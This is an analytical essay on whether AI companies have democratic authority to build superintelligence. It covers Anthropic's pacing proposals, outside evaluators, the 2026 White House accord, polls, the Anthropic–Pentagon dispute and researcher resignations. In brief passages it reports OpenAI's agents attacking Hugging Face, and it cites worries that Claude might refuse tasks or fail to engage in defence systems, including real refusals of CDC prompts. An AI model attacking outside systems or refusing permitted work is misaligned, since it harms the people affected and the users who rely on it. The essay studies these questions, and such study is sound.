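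The philosopher John Dewey, quoted in *Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024), thought that steam and electricity had changed how people live together more than anything before them, yet no electorate voted on either. If every technology that transforms society needs a prior vote, much of the modern world was built without proper authority, and few people would accept that conclusion.

Unlike early electrical engineers, the builders of AGI are deliberately trying to build a general replacement for human thinking, and several of them say that it might kill everyone. A society could reasonably let inventors proceed without a vote in ordinary cases and still demand one when the inventors themselves say their work could cause an irreversible disaster.

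Deciding when to hold a vote is harder, because companies approach AGI through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and no single release obviously needs a referendum. Voters would be poorly informed if the vote came before anyone understood the technology, but waiting until the decisive model exists would be too late. Lawmakers would have to choose a somewhat arbitrary threshold in advance, such as a level of capability or the use of AI to build its own successors.

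### Input and control

AI companies have invited the public to take part in some decisions. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, which is a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its AI model, Claude. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude models it sold. OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants in 2023 for experiments in collecting democratic input.

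Lazar and Pascal welcome such efforts but distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. Whoever accepts inputs has already set the agenda and decided where inputs are welcome. Anthropic chose the question, the participants and the principle to adopt, and it could have adopted none. Under democratic control, the public or its representatives could have put other questions on the agenda, including whether to train the model, and Anthropic would have had to follow their decisions.

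They expect the difference to matter most when the public interest conflicts with investors' returns, for instance over which data a company may use for training. They argue that once a company has taken tens of billions of dollars, investors' financial interests will determine its priorities whatever its legal structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had a duty to humanity and not to investors. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

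One proposed remedy is strong public oversight together with a "public option", a well-funded developer that works purely in the public interest. The public option would give citizens control over one laboratory but not over the private ones, and it might add another competitor to the AI race.

### Lawful products and willing customers

The simplest defence of the companies is that people may do what the law does not forbid. This is Nozick's presumption in favour of liberty, which gives less protection to dangerous activities that few people engage in. Most laws that apply to AI companies were written for other purposes, so the lack of a statute forbidding superintelligence is little evidence that any legislature has considered it.

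The companies also help decide what remains lawful. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill. According to Bullock, industry drafted the bill, and it would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. A company may lobby like anyone else, but it cannot then treat the lack of a prohibition as independent approval of what it does.

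Another defence is that people consent to AI by using it. Customers do agree to something when they sign up, and their willingness to pay is good evidence that they find the product useful. But customers can only accept risks to themselves. Even if a company had a billion users, about seven billion other people would share in any catastrophe without having agreed to anything.

Users' consent is also narrow. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct an essay has accepted the current model, but not the more dangerous successor her subscription helps pay for. She may have little choice if her employer requires the software or her competitors all use it. She cannot escape the risk by cancelling her account.

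### The argument from competition

Anthropic relies mainly on a different defence, that a careful company is better than a careless one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company's founding idea was to reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them and uses its reputation to make other companies compete on safety. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

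Suppose the existing AI companies have a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive. A more careful company enters the field, its rivals copy some of its methods, and the chance falls to 18%. That reduces expected deaths by 160 million. Anyone who believed these figures would have a very strong reason to start the company.

Even if starting a careful AI company cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 18%, its founders would lack the right to decide for everyone. A surgeon who knew that an operation would cut your risk of dying by the same amount would still need your permission. You could refuse, ask for a second opinion or look for a better treatment. The public has none of these choices when an AI company enters the field. The careful company also becomes a possible cause of the disaster, because the remaining 18% includes accidents with its own models.

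The comparison also omits options that only a public authority has. If a law that slowed every developer would lower the risk to 8%, the company could truthfully say that 18% is better than 20%, but the public would have good reason to prefer the law. A company that wants to reduce the risk should therefore not make such a law harder to pass.

The 18% figure holds only if the company does not speed up the race, and a new competitor may do so. Suppose the extra competition raises the original risk by 15%, from 20% to 23%, before the careful company's methods reduce it by a tenth. The resulting risk is 20.7%, higher than the 20% without the company. The company reduces risk overall only if the added competition raises the original risk by less than about 11%.

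Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because he considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

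The people who make these estimates are also unlikely to be a neutral sample. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI as an alternative to both. Each thought that starting a new company would help. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, and it has led to more competitors than most of the founders wanted.

Amodei argues that early models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight". This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to powerful models, but a weaker reason for a careful group to build its own, since outside researchers can study a company's models if the company or a law gives them access.

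### Why each company keeps racing

The companies also say that none of them can safely slow down alone. Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company gains 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gains 1 instead of 3.

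This reasoning explains why decent people might keep building something they fear. It supports a rule that binds both companies, but not a right to race while no rule exists. The calculation also leaves out the public, which bears the risk but has no say in the companies' choices.

The companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but then a few firms would set the pace for everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A pause that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the terms.

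### Slow governments and permissive ones

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI has gone from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In a passage from his September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he concludes that companies should set standards together while governments work on laws.

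Voluntary standards are better than nothing until governments act. But the companies cause much of the delay they complain about, because governments are slow only relative to the pace the companies have chosen. If a legislature needs two more years to decide, the companies could give it that time by slowing down. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation.

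In November 2026, Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, objected that Amodei asks for the public to have a say in how people use the technology but not in whether companies build it. It argued that any democratic process for such a technology would start with the decision to build. It also collected his remarks on timing. In February, he had said that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he would not arrange this yet because legislatures are so slow. In September, he told CBS that a group of democratic governments might help govern the technology, and that this would be "the work of years". Yet Amodei has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027. On that timetable, the public could get its say only after companies have made the most important decision, which is whether to build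 the technology.

Amodei hesitates to hand control to a government because he believes, as he told CBS, that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. The worry is reasonable, and Anthropic's dispute with the American military over the uses of its models makes it more concrete. But the risk that a government would abuse its power does not give the right to decide to Amodei, whom nobody elected and voters cannot remove.

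The companies' best answer is that an elected government has considered the matter and let them proceed. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the administration has repeatedly refused to support sweeping federal legislation and prefers what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

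This gives the companies some authority in the United States, because voters chose the president knowing that he favoured rapid development, and they can replace him. Even people who dislike the policy should acknowledge that a public official has taken a position. But the policy permits the companies to build these systems without requiring it, so they remain responsible for choosing to do so. Congress has also not voted on whether anyone may build superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

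The American government cannot give permission on behalf of foreigners. China's Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI, and the newspaper was unlikely to find American self-policing more acceptable. An election can also reverse a policy but may not reverse its effects. American voters gave the Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, but the new majority could not undo a loss of control over AI if one occurred before it took office.

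### Outside evaluators and a voluntary accord

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

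Outside evaluators arrived at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information could help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. The main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests powerful AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

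Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR is free to criticise publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

An early assessment shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That may be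 a good safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would say the same thing, and the public cannot tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction.

METR's presence still improves transparency, because before October people outside Anthropic had much less chance of learning that its claims were wrong. But an evaluator who finds a serious danger can only report it. Anthropic decides whether to stop, and no law requires it to let METR stay. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, also work alongside a bank's employees, but they represent a public authority that can give the bank orders.

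Government involvement has so far done little to compel these companies to act. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page long. The signatories promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the results and enforce fixes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in it.

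An elected president negotiated these terms, so the accord has more public authority than a company's blog post. But it covers how companies should build their models and leaves them free to build whatever they want. Each company also chooses its own auditor and, at the last layer, answers to a committee of its own board, the kind of body that Lazar and Pascal say cannot represent the public.

### What had changed by December 2026

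According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting with officials to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the accord still provides no penalty.

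On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his second essay, which proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of progress, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. He wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from adopting stronger protections in most areas.

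For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company that waits alone may lose ground to rivals, so some difference between its own rule and the proposed law is understandable, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it recommends for everybody.

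Anthropic also kept releasing new models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), notes that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop.

Several critics quoted by Common Dreams thought even the proposed law would be too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could give companies an official endorsement to continue. Bullock agreed with many of the proposals but predicted that Anthropic would in practice oppose strong legislation.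 He suggested testing this by having someone write the bill the essay describes and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

If Congress passed a strong version of Amodei's plan, the companies would lose some of their control, because officials could block a model against its developer's wishes. That would answer only part of Lazar and Pascal's complaint, because the plan assumes that companies should keep building ever more capable AI. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

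### What a poll can authorise

Opinion surveys are the closest substitute for a public vote on superintelligence, since no government has held a referendum on it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured the current course of fast, largely unregulated development.

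The sponsor wants a prohibition, and the 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence under certain conditions and people who never would. Someone who answers "not until it is safe" may agree with Amodei, who says he intends to build it safely. The wording also doesn't specify who would judge whether it is safe. With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so these ambiguities matter more than the sample size.

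Gallup found a similar preference for caution when it surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. The survey's sponsor had different priorities: the Special Competitive Studies Project wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. About 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible even with fewer rules. The question was about AI in general, so it did not directly measure support for a ban on superintelligence. Both surveys also came before the Hugging Face break-in and the arguments of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

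These results are useful evidence against the claim that the public has silently agreed to the race. Legislators can also take them as a sign that a stricter law might be popular. But a poll could not authorise a company to build superintelligence even if the percentages were reversed. The respondents had no duty to study the question, nobody can hold them to account for their answers, and people outside the United States were not asked.

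The same limits apply to opponents. A campaigner can cite the 64% as evidence that many Americans share her view, but it doesn't give her the authority to enforce it. Obsolete suggests a citizens' assembly or a national referendum on whether to allow recursive self-improvement. In an assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot could hear from the companies and their critics before recommending anything. A legislature could make the result of a referendum binding. Either would cover only one country, but the companies would no longer control the decision.

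## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses of its models

In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift two restrictions on the military's use of its AI model, Claude. The restrictions barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The government objected to the company's restraint because it limited what elected leaders could do, whereas critics of AI companies usually object that the companies build dangerous systems without public permission.

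### From a contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers eventually permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded the two disputed uses.

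In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

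In a January speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). On 24 February, he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

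Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced his order, which gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. He signed the formal documents on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

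### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

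| Date in 2026 | Court | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, Northern California | Should the court suspend Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continues? | Yes |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Should the court suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continues? | No |
| 27 August | Federal district court, Northern California | Were the three suspended actions lawful? | No; Anthropic won most of its claims |
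| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Was the § 4713 designation lawful? | Yes, by two votes to one |

In March, the Californian judge Rita Lin wrote that the ban appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). In August, she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process before acting, and that the company did not fit the definition in § 3252. She rejected a separate claim about the limits of presidential power, along with claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim measures. She made the injunction permanent and set aside the designation (Gellis and Masnick, 2026, *Supply chain risk*).

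The Washington court read the other statute more broadly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The judges pointed out that § 3252 is narrower, so the two courts' readings do not conflict.

The two rulings do conflict in their constitutional findings. Lin relied partly on Michael's memo justifying the designation, in which he wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk as it dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Washington majority found "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority concluded that Hegseth acted because the negotiations had failed.

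Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected a contract term, so a company that refused quietly might also have been designated. The memo supports Lin, since a supplier's remarks to the press are weak evidence of whether its software will work. Hegseth may well have had both motives. But wanting to avoid unreliable software explains why the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its own systems much better than it explains the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

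On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

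In California, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September decision, reported no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but not enforce the wider ban.

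### The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut his budget, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own foreign policy into its terms of service, a new president could find that contractors had already ruled out what voters elected him to do. People who like Anthropic's restrictions might object if a supplier refused to let the army use its software to defend an ally.

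The best evidence for the charge is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this arrangement as flexibility, but it would have given the company a say in particular operations. Commanders can't plan around a phone call whose outcome they can't predict, as they can around a fixed ban. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

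Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to it.

Amodei answered that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, Anthropic was only stating what its product should not be used for, as an aircraft manufacturer states a maximum load. Castro (2026) notes in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set operational limits.

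The comparison fits weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic knows a great deal about the mistakes Claude makes, and its objection to autonomous weapons would weaken if Claude became reliable enough. Its objection to surveillance was partly technical too, because it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also objected that the law had fallen behind the technology. An AI company has no more authority than anyone else to decide what the law should permit, though it can still decline to help, as other citizens can.

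The Pentagon held that the government is responsible for obeying the law, so a supplier need not build legal limits into its product. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, asked in Hendrix's interview whether the disputed uses were lawful. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, officials would usually answer that question first, possibly in secret. People under surveillance often don't know enough to sue. Elections do little to correct a programme that voters have never heard of, so Hegseth's appeal to democracy is weaker here than for a policy Congress had openly debated.

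### Refusing, attaching conditions and switching off

A company that declines to sell does not decide for the government, which can buy from someone else. Castro regards the dispute with Anthropic as an ordinary procurement disagreement. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic was not a spoiler, because it could not prevent the government from getting what it wanted.

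Anthropic's refusal would have had more power if only Claude could do the work, or if all the leading AI companies had refused together. Refusing to sell could then amount to deciding the policy. Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gives the government a way to respond in a genuine emergency. But using it to win a dispute over contract terms would stretch its purpose, as Castro warned before the deadline.

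Hendrix's other guest, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it incoherent to threaten a company with both this law and a supply-chain designation at once. The two threats don't strictly contradict each other, since a customer can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust, and that dependence makes the supplier more dangerous. The day after the designation, however, Michael still hoped to sign a contract, which is harder to explain.

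Conditions on a sale affect what the buyer can do later, so they need more justification than a refusal to sell. The buyer's consent provides much of that justification. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions, used Claude under them for about two years and could have stopped using it. Anthropic also explained its reasons, first in the emails and then in public, which is more than most suppliers do.

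It also matters whether a company enforces its conditions by contract or by training them into the model. If the Pentagon broke a written term, Anthropic would have to find out, which would be difficult because it cannot see the military's prompts, and then persuade a court. A restriction trained into a model takes effect without either step. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington court's majority opinion, relied on this difference. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

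Claude had already refused some government requests in 2025, when it turned down prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it. Testing cannot reveal every refusal, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but every company's models have this problem. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI of this kind, so the only remaining difference was the government's distrust of the company.

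Disabling a system that people already rely on is much harder to justify. They may have given up the alternatives, and the supplier can disable the system when they need it most. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Evidence in the Californian case showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate deployed models, but the Washington court thought it was enough that the company trained them and could supply updates.

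SpaceX, by contrast, can switch off its Starlink satellite internet service remotely, and Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Crimea with sea drones that used Starlink. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk, who runs SpaceX, had told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to extend it. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and Isaacson reports that Musk feared a nuclear response.

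The refusal was formally a decision not to provide a new service. But the Ukrainians had planned an attack believing that the coverage already existed, so for them the refusal had much the same effect as a shutdown. Whether a refusal amounts to a shutdown depends partly on what the supplier has led its users to expect. Anthropic had put its restrictions in writing, so the Pentagon had clearer warning.

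Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had gone further during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022, telling staff to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order. A Ukrainian military official said troops suddenly lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is true, Musk made the kind of operational decision that Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting to make. A sincere fear of nuclear war would be a serious reason, but Musk could have raised it with the Ukrainian and American governments, which had more information and answered to voters. To act without asking them, he would have needed good grounds to think there was no time.

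### What a constitutional victory shows

Judge Lin ruled that the government may not punish Anthropic for its opinions. Her ruling doesn't show that Anthropic was entitled to set limits on military AI, because the First Amendment would equally protect a company that campaigned for more autonomous weapons. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept the restrictions, and she wrote that it was free to choose another supplier. Like the jury that acquitted the Greenpeace volunteers, she did not decide whether the defiance was legitimate.

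Protecting companies from retaliation still helps the public decide. Voters learned about the disagreement because both sides discussed it publicly, and 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing catastrophic misuse. If companies expect to lose business for objecting openly, they are more likely to give up their safeguards in negotiations the public never hears about.

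The September ruling is no better as a test of legitimacy. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. That supports his authority over what the Pentagon installs, but it has no bearing on whether mass surveillance is acceptable or whether a company must assist with it.

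Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company's freedom to decline means little if an official can impose a penalty of that size for declining. Philip Pettit's idea of domination applies to this power too, even if Hegseth never uses it again, because other suppliers will take it into account before they object.

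### Leaving it to Congress

The day before the deadline, Castro argued that Congress, rather than Hegseth or Amodei, should set the limits of military AI in law, and that the Pentagon should publish detailed rules on human control and auditing. A statute would be far better authorised than a company's terms of service, and it would bind every supplier. Anthropic's restrictions apply only to its own products, and the company had already shown that it would give up most of them in negotiations.

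Castro's proposal does not address what a supplier should do until Congress acts. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's clause, officials could have begun new kinds of surveillance before legislators considered them. By refusing, Anthropic withheld only its own model, a modest step for a company to take without a mandate. If Congress later approved one of these uses after an open debate, Anthropic could still decline to sell. It would have a much weaker case for supplying a model with a trained-in restriction that obstructed the law.

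Most of the people whom American autonomous weapons might kill live abroad, and neither Congress nor Anthropic answers to them. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also leaves out people abroad, since it protects people in the United States and permits the analysis of foreign intelligence.

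## AI employees who resign or warn the public

Unlike Anthropic, which could withhold its model from the Pentagon, an employee can withhold only his own labour, but he can also tell the public what he has seen. Jacob Coxon did both on 8 September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

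Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Most of that time was at OpenAI, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

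*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. In the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says nobody should launch a gamble like this from a private company's Slack, the messaging service its staff use. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a pace, but he thought avoiding a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

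Two current colleagues then backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Hubinger's reply is harder to attribute to temperament than a single resignation is, because he was describing the state of his own work.

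The post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. Within days, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 5 October, Coxon told a New York City Council hearing that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned they could face subpoenas.

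It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had already alarmed the industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported slowing down two days before Coxon resigned.

### Two letters from inside the industry

The best-known early example is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to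 sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize them over risks, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to welcome open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that trade secrets still needed protection.

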